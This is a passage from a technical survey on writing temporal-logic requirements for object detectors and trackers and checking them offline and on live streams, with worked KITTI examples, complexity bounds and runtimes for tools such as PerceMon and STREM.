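where the comparison of areas from the previous section replaces the IoU. The rule now compares only neighbouring frames, because boxes further apart in time may not overlap. In the KITTI stream, the way of matching changes the result:

| Objects match if | Changes of class between neighbouring frames |
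|---|---|
| they have the same ID | 4: ID 2 in frames 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| their IoU is at least 0.5 | 3: the cyclist in frames 2 and 3, and the person on the right in frame 3 |
| their boxes overlap at all | 6: the same three, and one each in frames 1, 4 and 5 |

With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the rule no longer reports the changes in frames 4 and 5, which probably came from the numbering error. It also detects that a "car" appears on top of the person on the right in frame 3, a change that the IDs concealed because the car's ID was not in frame 2. If any overlap counts as a match, the narrow pedestrian box on the rider matches the cyclist's wide box, which adds three false alarms.

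No IoU threshold works in every case. The person on the right moves so far between frames 1 and 2 that their two boxes have an IoU of only 0.44, while two of the three false pairs have IoUs of 0.48 and 0.49. A threshold low enough to match the person's boxes therefore also brings back false alarms.

Unlike an ID, a box can also match more than one object in a frame. The person on the right in frame 2 matches two boxes in frame 3, a pedestrian and a car. With ∀id₂, both must be pedestrians, so the rule is false. With ∃id₂ and ∧, one pedestrian is enough, but the rule also fails whenever a person moves too far for the boxes to match.

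Overlap is least suitable for rules about disappearance. When a cyclist rides behind a van, the van's box covers the place where the cyclist was, so a rule based on overlap would match the van to the cyclist and miss the disappearance. Matching by boxes also cannot re-identify an object after a long gap. Engineers still need a tracker for these rules, and a reported violation may come from a tracking error.

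### Tools for writing formulas

Engineers without training in logic can write requirements as short programs. In *PyFoReL*, Anderson, Hekmatnejad and Fainekos describe a Python-like language and a translator that converts it into several temporal logics, including TQTL and STPL. The language has statements for declaring variables, defining and calling functions, writing conditions, applying temporal operators, and inserting temporal logic directly. The translator turns indented lines into subformulas and joins successive lines with "and".

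Their example is the requirement that at least one frame contains two different cars. The engineer defines one function that tests whether an object is a car and another that tests whether two objects differ. The requirement itself then takes five short lines, beginning with "eventually" and "exists obj1, obj2". The resulting formula is

◇∃id₁.∃id₂.(id₁ ≠ id₂ ∧ C(id₁) = car ∧ C(id₂) = car)

The KITTI stream satisfies the formula only because of the doubtful car in frame 3. Without the condition id₁ ≠ id₂, both variables could refer to the car on the left, and the formula would be true from frame 0.

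The translator checks the program for wrong indentation and undefined functions, then checks the resulting formula for undeclared variables, variables used out of scope and mismatched types. These checks are useful because the STPL grammar alone allows a formula to use a variable that no quantifier has introduced. They don't catch the mistake of putting an implication under "there exists", because the formula is still well-formed. The Python style may make this mistake more likely, since "exists obj2: if obj1 == obj2: …" reads naturally and would produce such a formula.

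Anderson and colleagues call the tool preliminary. They had not yet proved that a program and its translation are always equivalent, and they planned to create templates for non-experts and run a user study. No user study results show whether engineers make fewer mistakes with the tool.

Newer tools for writing formal specifications use AI. One is SpecForge, a commercial tool described in Imiron's *SpecForge User Guide*. SpecForge is based on Lilo, a language for specifying systems that change over time, and works inside the code editor VSCode or from Python. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also expect that language models could translate English requirements into STPL.

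Translation doesn't remove the ambiguity of the English, though. Their persistence requirement reads "each object in a frame must exist in the next 2 frames", but their formula checks only new objects. A literal translation would check every object in every frame and find five violations in the KITTI stream instead of three. Both formulas are valid translations, so someone has to decide which rule the company wants.

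The person or program that writes a formula can test it on short streams with a known answer. For a trajectory rule, one stream should contain a box that jumps across the image while other objects are in view. The printed formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues would hold on that stream even though the box jumps, which would make the mistake obvious.

Requirements can also be learned from data, though in 2021 Fainekos and colleagues listed this as an open challenge and wrote that there was no systematic way to extract requirements from perception data. One difficulty is that a rule learned from a detector's output also fits the detector's faults. Suppose a program looks for the strictest confidence rule that the KITTI stream satisfies. The largest relative drop is from 0.75 to 0.57, so the program would replace the factor 0.9 with 0.76, and the drop that the engineer wanted to find would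 count as normal. Learning from human labels avoids this problem for classes and boxes, but human labels have no confidence scores from which to learn a limit.

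## Checking a recording offline and what it costs

An offline monitor could evaluate a formula by following the definitions of the operators. This needs little memory but a lot of time, because each nested □ or ◇ multiplies the work by the number of frames, and each nested object quantifier multiplies it by the number of objects.

Without freeze quantifiers, a monitor can avoid most of the repetition. Whether □*p* holds in frame 3 does not depend on how the monitor reached that frame, so it can compute the answer once and store it. The time to check an MTL formula therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the recording. With a freeze quantifier, the answer in frame 3 may also depend on which frame is stored in *x*, so a single stored answer may not be enough.

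### Why full TPTL is hard to monitor

In 2006, Nicolas Markey and Jean-François Raskin proved that checking a single finite recording against a TPTL formula is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm solves such a problem in polynomial time. Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014), in *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words*, proved the same for Raskin's form of time constraint with whole-number time stamps. They also showed that polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem.

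Markey and Raskin's proof turns statements about true-or-false variables, such as "for every value of *a* there is a value of *b* such that exactly one of them is true", into TPTL formulas. Deciding whether such a statement is true is a standard PSPACE-hard problem when "for every" and "there is" can alternate many times.

Five frames are enough to encode the example. Let *first* be true in frames 0 and 1, *second* in frames 2 and 3, and *last* in frame 4. Storing frame 0 in *x* means that *a* is true, and storing frame 1 means that it is false. In the same way, *y* holds frame 2 if *b* is true and frame 3 if it is false. In frame 4 the monitor can read off both choices from the number of frames that have passed:

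□(*first* → *x*.◇(*second* ∧ *y*.◇(*last* ∧ ¬(F − *x* = 4 ↔ F − *y* = 2))))

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". Each additional variable adds two frames and one freeze quantifier but doubles the number of combinations. With 20 variables, the recording has 41 frames, and a monitor that tries every combination checks about a million of them.

Nobody would write this formula as a requirement for a detector, but the result means that a program that accepts every TPTL formula will probably be very slow on some of them. The same is true for STPL, which contains TPTL.

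Object quantifiers cause a similar problem even without a freeze quantifier. Frame 0 of the KITTI stream contains a car and three other objects, so "id₁ is a car" can serve as a true-or-false variable. A formula with alternating quantifiers, ∀id₁.∃id₂.∀id₃.∃id₄ and so on, can then encode the same statements in one frame.

Real requirements use few variables, which keeps checking manageable. An evaluation depends only on the current frame, the frames stored in the variables and the part of the formula left to check. With *n* frames and *r* time variables, there are at most *n* × *n*^*r* combinations of frames for each part of the formula. This number is polynomial in *n* if *r* is fixed, but it grows quickly with *r*. In a recording of 200 frames, there are 20,100 ways to choose a stored frame and a current frame that is the same or later. With two stored frames, the second no earlier than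 the first and no later than the current frame, there are about 1.35 million.

### Formulas whose variables do not mix

Dokhanchi and colleagues allow any number of time variables, as long as the part of the formula under one freeze quantifier uses no variable from another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues adapt this independence condition to STPL. They call an STPL formula "almost arbitrarily nested" (AAN) if it uses no time or object variable inside the scope of another freeze quantifier.

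The following formula is inside the AAN fragment. It requires that whenever the cyclist is missing, a cyclist detection returns within 0.1 seconds and then lasts for at least 0.05 seconds:

□(¬*p* → *x*.◇(τ − *x* ≤ 0.1 ∧ *p* ∧ *y*.□(τ − *y* ≤ 0.05 → *p*)))

The part that starts with *y* doesn't mention *x*, so it has one truth value per frame. The monitor can work out this row first and then treat it like any other basic statement:

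| Formula | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (a cyclist is present) | true | true | false | true | false | true |
| *y*.□(…) | true | false | false | false | false | true |
| *x*.◇(…) | true | false | false | true | true | true |
| ¬*p* → *x*.◇(…) | true | true | false | true | true | true |
| the whole formula | false | false | false | true | true | true |

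The KITTI stream violates the formula because the cyclist detection that returns in frame 3 is gone again in frame 4.

Suppose the engineer adds a second limit, so that the detection has to last only until 0.1 seconds after *x*. The inner part becomes *y*.□((τ − *y* ≤ 0.05 ∧ τ − *x* ≤ 0.1) → *p*), which uses *x* under the freeze quantifier for *y*, so the formula is outside the fragment. In frame 3, the inner part is now true if *x* holds frame 1, because frame 4 comes too late to count, but false if *x* holds frame 2. The monitor therefore needs a separate row for every frame that *x* might hold, instead of a single row. Adding a dependent second variable multiplies the work by the number of frames, whereas adding an independent one only doubles it.

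The fragment contains the TPTL version of every MTL formula, because each time limit can have its own variable. It also contains some rules that MTL cannot express. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked a simulated automatic transmission against the rule that shifting from first gear through second and third to fourth takes at least 8 seconds. Their search found a simulated drive in which these shifts took 6.68 seconds.

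Some formulas outside the fragment only need rewriting. The cyclist rule in TQTL uses *x* under the freeze quantifier for *y*, but *y* only names the current frame. STPL can refer to the current frame without storing it, so this version is inside:

□∀id₁@*x*.((C(id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(id₁) > 0.7) → □(F − *x* ≤ 5 → ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁ ∧ C(id₂) = cyclist ∧ P(id₂) > 0.6)))

The same applies to the trajectory rule that Balakrishnan and colleagues published, which ties both objects to their frames, though the corrected version with ∀id₂ ties only one to its frame. A rule requiring every later score to lie between the scores from two earlier frames is different because it needs both earlier frames at once.

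### The algorithm

Hekmatnejad and colleagues extend the TPTL algorithm by Dokhanchi and colleagues to handle objects and regions. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, solving small parts of the problem first and storing the answers to use in larger parts.

1. The monitor splits the formula at its freeze quantifiers and starts with the innermost piece.
2. It takes each frame in turn as the frozen frame. Since *x* now has a known value, every time limit in the piece is simply true or false in each frame.
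3. It scans the recording backwards, from the last frame to the frozen one. In each frame it evaluates the smallest subformulas first and then the ones that contain them.
4. It stores the result for the frozen frame, and the next piece outwards reads the stored results as if they were a basic statement.

The backward scan makes the temporal operators quick to evaluate because the monitor only needs the values for the current frame and the one after it. □φ is true in a frame if φ is true there and □φ is true in the next frame. φ U ψ is true in a frame if ψ is true there, or if φ is true there and φ U ψ is true in the next frame.

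Object variables turn each truth value into a table with one cell for each assignment of objects to the variables. With three variables and up to five objects per frame, a table has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. As with quality values, ∀ takes the minimum and ∃ the maximum, where false is less than true.

### The class rule on three frames

The rule that no object changes class is □∀id₁@*x*.□∀id₂.(id₂ = id₁ → C(id₂) = C(id₁)). It has one freeze quantifier, so the monitor splits it into the part after ∀id₁@*x* and the □ in front. The classes in the first three frames of the KITTI stream are:

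| ID | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | car | car |
| 2 | cyclist | cyclist | pedestrian |
| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 4 | pedestrian | absent | absent |

The monitor first freezes frame 0 and starts its scan in frame 2. For id₁ = 2 it fills four cells, one for each id₂. The cells for id₂ = 1 and id₂ = 3 are true because the IDs differ. The cell for id₂ = 4 cannot cause a violation because frame 2 has no such object. The cell for id₂ = 2 is false because ID 2 was a cyclist in frame 0 and is a pedestrian in frame 2, so the minimum is false.

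In frame 1, ID 2 is still a cyclist, so the comparison for that frame succeeds. The inner □ stays false, however, because it also depends on its value at frame 2, which is false. The next table gives the value of the inner □ at each step of the scan.

| Frozen frame | Scanned frame | id₁ = 1 | id₁ = 2 | id₁ = 3 | id₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | true | true |
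| 0 | 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 1 | 2 | true | false | true | absent |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | true | absent |
| 2 | 2 | true | true | true | absent |

The quantifier ∀id₁ takes the minimum of the last row for each frozen frame. Frames 0 and 1 fail because of ID 2. Frame 2 passes because the three-frame recording has no later frame to compare it with. On the full stream it would fail too, since ID 2 is a cyclist again in frame 3. The outer □ then scans these three results backwards and gives true in frame 2 and false in frames 1 and 0, so the stream violates the rule.

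The monitor evaluates the comparison at most 96 times, once for each of the 4 × 4 assignments of objects in each of the six pairs of a frozen frame and a scanned frame. Only 67 of the 96 assignments refer to objects that are in the two frames, and both variables have the same ID in only 19 of them. For all six frames, the limit is 21 pairs times 25 assignments, or 525.

A special-purpose program could be much faster. It would store each ID's class when the ID first appears and compare all later classes with it, which is enough because classes that all equal the first one also equal each other. The general algorithm doesn't use such shortcuts because it must also handle rules where comparing with the first frame is not enough, such as a limit on how far a score may fall.

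### What each factor in the bound means

For formulas in the AAN fragment without regions, the time grows at most in proportion to

*s*^*k* × *v* × *m* × *n*²

| Factor | Meaning | Why it appears |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of frames | The monitor scans the recording again for every frozen frame, hence the square. |
| *m* | number of subformulas | Each one needs a value in every scanned frame. |
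| *v* | number of freeze quantifiers | Each one adds another round of scans. |
| *s* | largest number of objects in a frame | Each object variable can stand for any of them. |
| *k* | largest number of object variables in use at once | The table has *s* cells for one variable, *s*² for two and *s*³ for three. |

The fragment therefore guarantees polynomial time only if the number of object variables is limited. The AAN definition sets no such limit, because it restricts only what a formula may use under a freeze quantifier. The examples in Hekmatnejad and colleagues' work use at most four or five object variables.

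Storing every value takes memory proportional to *s*^*k* × *m* × *n*. The tool keeps only the values for the current and next frames, plus one result per frozen frame, which reduces this to *s*^*k* × (*m* + *n*) for formulas without regions.

Dokhanchi and colleagues measured the effects of *n* and *v* on running time separately, using formulas without objects on a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon server and averaging 100 runs per formula. With one time variable and two temporal operators after the freeze quantifier, checking took 0.077 seconds for 1,000 samples, 0.326 for 2,000 and 8.5 for 10,000. Ten times as many samples took about 110 times as long, close to the predicted 100. A second variable roughly doubled the time for 1,000 samples, to 0.151 seconds. The slowest formula had eight variables and took 137 seconds for 10,000 samples.

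An hour of video at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames. At the same rate of growth, checking the one-variable formula would take about 11 minutes, which is acceptable offline. Whether a check is practical depends on the number of object variables in the formula.

### Rectangles or quadtrees

Formulas with regions add two factors to the checking time. The first is the largest number of frames that a time limit covers, which is up to 26 for a one-second limit at 25 frames per second. The second is the time needed to combine two regions, which depends on how the monitor stores them.

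The simplest way to store a region is as a list of rectangles, with four numbers for each. The monitor computes a union by joining the two lists, so their lengths add. It computes an intersection by intersecting every rectangle in one list with every rectangle in the other, so their lengths multiply.

This matters most for the spatial *until*, which combines both operations in every frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count the largest possible number of rectangles as the scan moves back through the last five frames:

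| Formula | Last frame | One earlier | Two earlier | Three earlier | Four earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* Uˢ *T* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (*T* Uˢ *T*) Uˢ (*T* Uˢ *T*) | 1 | 4 | 15 | 64 | 325 |
| the same, nested once more | 1 | 8 | 135 | 8,704 | 2,829,125 |

Most of these rectangles must overlap or repeat each other. If every *T* is the same object's box, five frames contain only five boxes. Their edges lie on at most ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, which divide the image into at most 121 cells. Every union or intersection of the boxes consists of whole cells, apart from points on the lines, so a list without overlaps never needs more than 121 rectangles. The number of rectangles grows so quickly because of how the regions are stored. The tool by Hekmatnejad and colleagues limits this growth by merging the fragments after each operation.

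A quadtree avoids the problem differently. It divides the image into four quadrants and keeps dividing each one until every square lies completely inside or outside the region. To combine two regions, the monitor visits each square at most once, so the number of visits has a fixed upper limit however many operations came before. That limit is high, because at pixel precision an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over a million cells, and doubling the resolution quadruples that number. In three dimensions, where the structure is called an octree, doubling the resolution multiplies the number of cells by eight.

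Quadtrees are also wasteful for single boxes. In frame 0 of the KITTI stream, the top edge of the left car's box is at *y* = 151, which does not line up with the larger squares, so the quadtree needs about 160 single-pixel squares along this edge alone. The list needs four numbers for the whole box.

Some formulas are quick to check with lists. Nested spatial *always* operators only intersect boxes, so the result is a single box and the time grows linearly with the number of frames. For nested spatial *eventually* operators, the time bound is *n*² for one level, and each further level raises the exponent by one.

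### Runtimes on driving data

Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed their tool on recordings with up to 24 objects per frame from Berkeley DeepDrive, a public collection of driving videos. They called the tool, which is written in C, from Matlab on a Windows 10 computer with a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i7-8550U laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The table gives the time in seconds for each rule.

| Rule | Object variables | Freeze quantifiers | 25 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
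|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every box stays inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| No box ever changes (spatial operators) | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.119 | 0.176 |
| Some object moves right between two frames | 2 | 1 | 0.132 | 2.76 | 11.31 |
| Explained disappearance (distance between centres) | 3 | 1 | 1.16 | 10.41 | 33.69 |
| Explained disappearance (overlapping boxes) | 3 | 1 | 2.23 | 16.07 | 46.88 |
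| No box ever changes (compared with a frozen box) | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 16.32 | 63.52 |

The second and last rules express the same requirement. The second is written as □ˢσ(id) = ◇ˢσ(id), and the last compares each box with a stored one. On 200 frames, the second rule took 0.176 seconds and the last took 63.52, about 360 times as long. The second rule has no freeze quantifier and only one object variable, so the monitor doesn't have to compare every pair of frames or every pair of objects. The two formulas may differ in how they treat objects that disappear, but an engineer with a slow rule should look for a version without a freeze quantifier before buying a faster computer.

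Hekmatnejad and colleagues attribute the 63.52 seconds to the formula having the most spatial operators in the test. The formula also compares each box with a frozen one, which probably adds to the time. Their tool evaluates a region expression only once if it contains no frozen object, but here it has to repeat the evaluation for every frozen frame.

At 25 frames per second, 200 frames are eight seconds of video, so the slowest rule took about eight times as long as the recording. If the checking time keeps growing with the square of the recording's length, an hour of video would take about five months to check. Cutting the hour into 450 clips of 200 frames would reduce the time to about eight hours. The monitor would then miss violations that involve frames from two clips, so a rule with a time limit needs clips that overlap by at least that limit.

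One experiment measured the effect of crowded scenes by running the disappearance rule with overlapping boxes on 25 frames, edited to contain a chosen number of objects each. The rule has three object variables, so under the bound, doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by 2³ = 8.

| Most objects in a frame | Time (s) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | |
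| 10 | 0.441 | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 2.419 | 5.5 times |
| 40 | 20.027 | 8.3 times |

Over all three doublings, the checking time grew 334-fold, roughly as the number of objects to the power of 2.8. The predicted growth was 512-fold. In the last doubling, the time grew slightly more than predicted, possibly because tables with 64,000 cells no longer fit into the processor's fastest memory. With 40 objects, a realistic number for a busy crossing, checking one second of video took 20 seconds.

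The number of objects would also explain why the tool checked the same rule on 390 labelled KITTI images in less than two seconds but took 47 seconds on 200 Berkeley DeepDrive frames. According to the bound, this would happen if the KITTI images had at most about five objects each.

Much of this computation is avoidable in rules that look for the same object in another frame. The condition id₂ = id₁ excludes all but one value of id₂, but the algorithm still fills the cells for the others. A monitor that looked up the matching ID directly would reduce the computation by a factor of *s* for each such variable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest filling the tables in parallel, which would shorten the running time but not reduce the total computation.

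### Faster algorithms for TPTL

Before 2016, TPTL monitors worked by rewriting the formula as they went through the recording. Dokhanchi and colleagues mention one whose running time grew exponentially with the length of the formula. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the quadratic growth of running time with the number of frames.

*Monitoring Temporal Logic with Clock Variables* (Elgyutt, Ferrère and Henzinger, 2018) gives an algorithm for TPTL with one time variable whose running time is linear in the length of the recording. Ghorbel and Prabhu also reached linear time for one variable in 2022. Such algorithms are possible because a formula contains only a few time limits. If the largest limit is one second, every comparison gives the same result whether *x* holds a time two seconds ago or ten, so the monitor can treat these cases as one instead of scanning separately for each. Feng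 and colleagues use the same fact to cap the stored values in their proofs.

Frozen objects don't have this property. The class rule compares an object's class with its class in the frozen frame, however long ago that was, and the overlap rule needs the exact edges of an old box. Linear-time algorithms for TPTL therefore don't carry over directly to STPL formulas that compare attributes across frames. They could speed up formulas that use a freeze quantifier only for a time limit, such as the rule about gaps between cyclist detections.

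Ghorbel and Prabhu's 2024 algorithm for STL\*, the extension of STL that stores signal values, deals with a similar difficulty, because stored values have no cap either. It works with whole intervals in which a subformula stays true instead of individual samples, so it can check long recordings against formulas with two or three nested freeze variables, which the AAN fragment excludes. Detector output may benefit less, since a flickering detector breaks these intervals into short pieces. In the KITTI stream, "a cyclist is present" changes truth value four times in six frames.

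## Checking a live stream and searching large recordings

The offline algorithm starts at the last frame of a recording and works backwards. While a car is still driving, there is no last frame, and a formula about the future may depend on frames that the detector has not yet produced.

The persistence rule requires a new object to stay for at least two more frames. When frame 0 of the KITTI stream arrives, all four of its objects are new, so it is too early to know whether they will stay. *Translating point-in-time Metric Temporal Logic to Timed Automata* (Eeten-Jeppsson, 2021) handles such cases with two readings of a formula. The weak reading is true if nothing has gone wrong so far. The strong reading is true only if the frames received so far already meet every requirement. The verdict is final if the readings agree. At frame 0 the weak reading is true and the strong one is false, so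 the verdict is open. Frame 1 arrives without ID 4, which makes the weak reading false too, and the monitor can report a violation.

An "always within the next two frames" rule can therefore fail early but pass only at the end of the window, whereas an "eventually within the next two frames" rule can pass early but fail only at the end.

### History and horizon

A formula's *horizon* is the number of later frames that can affect its verdict on the current frame, and its *history* is the number of earlier frames that can. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) computes both from the structure of an MTL formula. The table gives time limits in frames.

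| Formula | Horizon | History |
|---|---|---|
| a basic statement *p* | 0 | 0 |
| ¬φ | same as φ | same as φ |
| φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, φ → ψ | the larger of the two | the larger of the two |
| ◇[*a*, *b*] φ, □[*a*, *b*] φ | horizon of φ plus *b* | same as φ |
| φ at some or every frame from *a* to *b* frames ago | same as φ | history of φ plus *b* |

Nested time limits add up to give the horizon. Suppose a missing cyclist detection has to return within 0.1 seconds and then last for at least 0.05 seconds. At 25 frames per second, the first limit covers two frames and the second covers one, so the horizon is three frames.

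The same calculation works for rules about objects. Without its outer □, which an online monitor does not need, the persistence rule is

∀id₁@*x*.(*new* → □(F − *x* ≤ 2 → ∃id₂.(id₂ = id₁)))

The condition *new* depends on the previous frame, so the history is 1. The □ covers two later frames, so the horizon is 2. The monitor needs a buffer of four frames: the one it is judging, one before it and two after it. At 25 frames per second, each verdict comes 0.08 seconds late.

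| Arriving frame | Time (s) | Frames in buffer | Frame judged | New objects in it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 | none | | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0, 1 | none | | |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 to 2 | 0 | IDs 1, 2, 3, 4 | violated by ID 4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0 to 3 | 1 | none | satisfied |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1 to 4 | 2 | none | satisfied |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 to 5 | 3 | IDs 4, 5 | violated by both |

The monitor never reaches a verdict on frames 4 and 5 because the stream ends. A monitor that reports violations as soon as they are certain would report them one frame earlier in both cases.

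If the engineer writes the limit in frames, the delay depends on the frame rate. The cyclist rule looks five frames ahead, which takes 0.2 seconds at 25 frames per second and 0.5 seconds at 10. If the engineer writes the limit as one second instead, the delay is one second at any frame rate, and only the buffer size changes. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second.

Without a time limit, the horizon can be infinite. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) avoids this by allowing only finite limits, which it describes as enough for many real-time requirements. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) proves that bounded memory also suffices for some formulas without limits, such as □ψ, if ψ has a finite horizon. For □ψ, the monitor only has to store the lowest value so far. The class rule does not benefit from this, because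 it compares every frame with all later ones.

Dokhanchi and colleagues also suggest that a monitor can avoid waiting for later data if a model of the system can predict the next few states. The monitor appends these predictions to the data it has and estimates the verdict immediately. For a detector, the model would have to predict future outputs, including mistakes.

### Formulas about the past

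A formula that refers only to the present and the past has a horizon of zero, so the monitor can evaluate each frame when it arrives. Many rules about the future have a past-only counterpart. For example, the class rule, limited to one second, can be written as "every object in this frame had the same class whenever it appeared during the last second". ID 2 violates this version in frame 2, as soon as its class changes. The future version would detect the same conflict but assign the violation to the earlier frame.

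The cyclist rule can also be rewritten to check past frames, so that if an object was a cyclist with a score above 0.7 in any of the last five frames, it must be a cyclist with a score above 0.6 now. The monitor would then report the weak detection in frame 1 immediately. This is possible because the original rule sets a condition for every frame within its limit, so one bad frame is enough to violate it. If a rule requires something in at least one frame, such as the return of a cyclist within 0.1 seconds, the monitor can't report a violation until the limit expires.

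Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a monitoring tool for STL that rewrites any formula with a finite horizon as one about the past. This procedure, called *pastification*, moves the evaluation to the end of the horizon. For example, "if there is a request now, a grant follows within five steps" becomes "if there was a request five steps ago, there has been a grant since". The rewritten formula is easier to monitor, but the verdict doesn't come any sooner.

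A formula about the past can still need a lot of memory. At 25 frames per second, the one-second class rule needs a buffer of 26 frames. Without the time limit, the buffer would grow for as long as the car drives. Dokhanchi and colleagues avoid this for MTL by storing results instead of data. For example, "*p* has always held" is true now if *p* is true now and the stored result for the previous frame was true. A monitor for objects would need a separate stored result for every ID.

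### PerceMon

PerceMon, Balakrishnan and colleagues' tool for monitoring STQL formulas, is built around a C++ library that receives one frame at a time and keeps the frames in a first-in, first-out buffer. The formula's history and horizon determine the buffer's size, so PerceMon requires both to be finite. A separate wrapper converts an application's data into the library's format.

They connected PerceMon to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which lets separate programs exchange messages on named channels called *topics*:

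1. CARLA renders the street, and a ROS wrapper publishes the camera images on a topic.
2. The YOLO detector reads the images and publishes boxes, classes and scores.
3. The DeepSORT tracker reads the detections and adds track IDs.
4. PerceMon reads the tracked objects, adds them to its buffer and evaluates the formula.

The programs only need to agree on the message format, so a detector written in C and a tracker written in Python can work together. The monitor could also run on a real vehicle that uses ROS.

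Balakrishnan and colleagues simulated two situations in which detectors often fail: a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping into the road. They monitored the rule against objects that appear out of nowhere and the rule about smooth trajectories. Both rules look back one frame and never forward, so monitoring them needs a buffer of only two frames and causes no delay. Extra vehicles in the scene raised the number of objects. The table gives the average time per frame in microseconds.

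| Average number of objects | Appearing objects | Smooth trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 14 | 23 |
| 10 | 540 | 630 |

At 25 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 40,000 microseconds, so even the slowest case uses less than 2% of the available time.

Each rule has two object variables, so in theory the time per frame should grow with the square of the number of objects. It should quadruple from five to ten objects, but it rose 39-fold for one rule and 27-fold for the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not discuss this jump. Some frames may have had far more objects than the average of ten, or the larger tables may have needed slower memory. The cause matters for a busy crossing with 40 objects. The first rule would take about 9 milliseconds per frame there if the time grows with the square from ten objects on, but 0.8 seconds if every doubling multiplies it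 by 39.

The test measures only speed. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how often YOLO or DeepSORT violated the rules in the two scenarios, or how many of the alarms were false. They also did not test any formula with a horizon or with a history longer than one frame.

### Searching with spatial regular expressions

Anderson, Fainekos and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions*, gain speed by leaving out STPL's computationally demanding comparisons between frames. Their Spatial Regular Expressions (SpREs) work like the regular expressions programmers use to search text, but they search sequences of video frames instead of letters.

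The basic unit of a SpRE is a statement φ about a single frame. It can use the region operations of S4u, distances and areas, and "there exists" for objects within that frame. A class name stands for the boxes of all objects of that class, so nonempty(pedestrian ⊓ cyclist) means that some pedestrian's box overlaps some cyclist's box. Larger patterns combine these statements:

- *Q*₁ · *Q*₂ matches *Q*₁ followed directly by *Q*₂.
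- *Q*₁ | *Q*₂ matches either one.
- *Q*\* matches any number of repetitions of *Q*, including none.
- *Q*{*m*, *n*} matches between *m* and *n* repetitions, and *Q*{*m*,} matches *m* or more.

One of their queries looks for a pedestrian whom a car hides, who then becomes visible, and whom a car hides again. With a cyclist instead of a car, it can run on the KITTI stream. Let *overlap* be the statement above, and let *apart* mean that the frame contains a pedestrian but no such overlap. The pattern is

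*overlap*{1,} · *apart*{1,} · *overlap*{1,}

The search tool, STREM, translates the pattern into an automaton, a machine that moves between numbered states as it reads the frames. Here state 1 means the first part of the pattern has begun, and states 2 and 3 stand for the other two parts.

| Frame | True statement | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *overlap* | 1 |
| 1 | *apart* | 2 |
| 2 | *apart* | 2 |
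| 3 | *overlap* | 3 (match found) |
| 4 | *apart* | none, so the search stops |

STREM reports frames 0 to 3. Frames 3 to 5 also fit the pattern, but STREM returns only non-overlapping matches, and frame 3 already belongs to the first one. In other patterns, one frame can make several statements true, such as when it contains both a car and a truck. STREM then tracks several states at once.

For queries without region operations, the running time grows in proportion to the number of frames, the number of objects per frame, the size of the statements and the number of transitions in the automaton. For STPL, it grows with the square of the recording's length. Region operations add to the running time.

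Anderson and colleagues searched Woven Planet Perception, a driving dataset with 360 scenes, over 300,000 images and 1.2 million labelled objects. They found 62 sequences in which a pedestrian's box overlaps a cyclist's, which could help train detectors that confuse the two. The query for a pedestrian hidden twice by cars had 336 matches. STREM found over 20,000 matches in 296 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

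STREM can also search live data. When a new frame arrives, it matches the pattern backwards from that frame, so it never waits for later ones. It has to look back only as far as the pattern's longest possible match. Anderson and colleagues ran a query in CARLA that looks for up to 200 frames with a traffic sign, followed by a frame in which a vehicle or pedestrian covers a sign, so it needs at most 201 frames. A pattern with \* has no such limit, so they recommend setting a maximum length. They measured speed on the labelled recordings, not in these live runs.

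### What SpREs miss

These SpREs cannot require that the *same* object appear in several frames. In the KITTI match, the pedestrian in frame 0 is the rider whom SqueezeDet reported twice, while the pedestrian in frame 1 is the person on the right. The pattern also cannot compare an object's score, class or box with one from an earlier frame, and it counts frames instead of seconds.

Anderson and colleagues recommend validating the matches with STPL. An engineer could run a fast SpRE search first, then a slow STPL rule only on the clips it finds. If the search found ten of the previous section's 450 clips, the slowest rule would take about 11 minutes instead of eight hours.

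The pattern has to be loose enough to catch every possible violation, and the engineer should check the whole clip around a match, because STREM can skip a violation that overlaps an earlier match. For example, a cyclist who turns into a pedestrian always produces a frame with a cyclist followed by a frame with a pedestrian, which fits the pattern cyclist · pedestrian. In the KITTI stream, STREM would report frames 0 to 1 and 3 to 4 for this pattern, but not the real class change between frames 1 and 2, because frame 1 already belongs to the first match.

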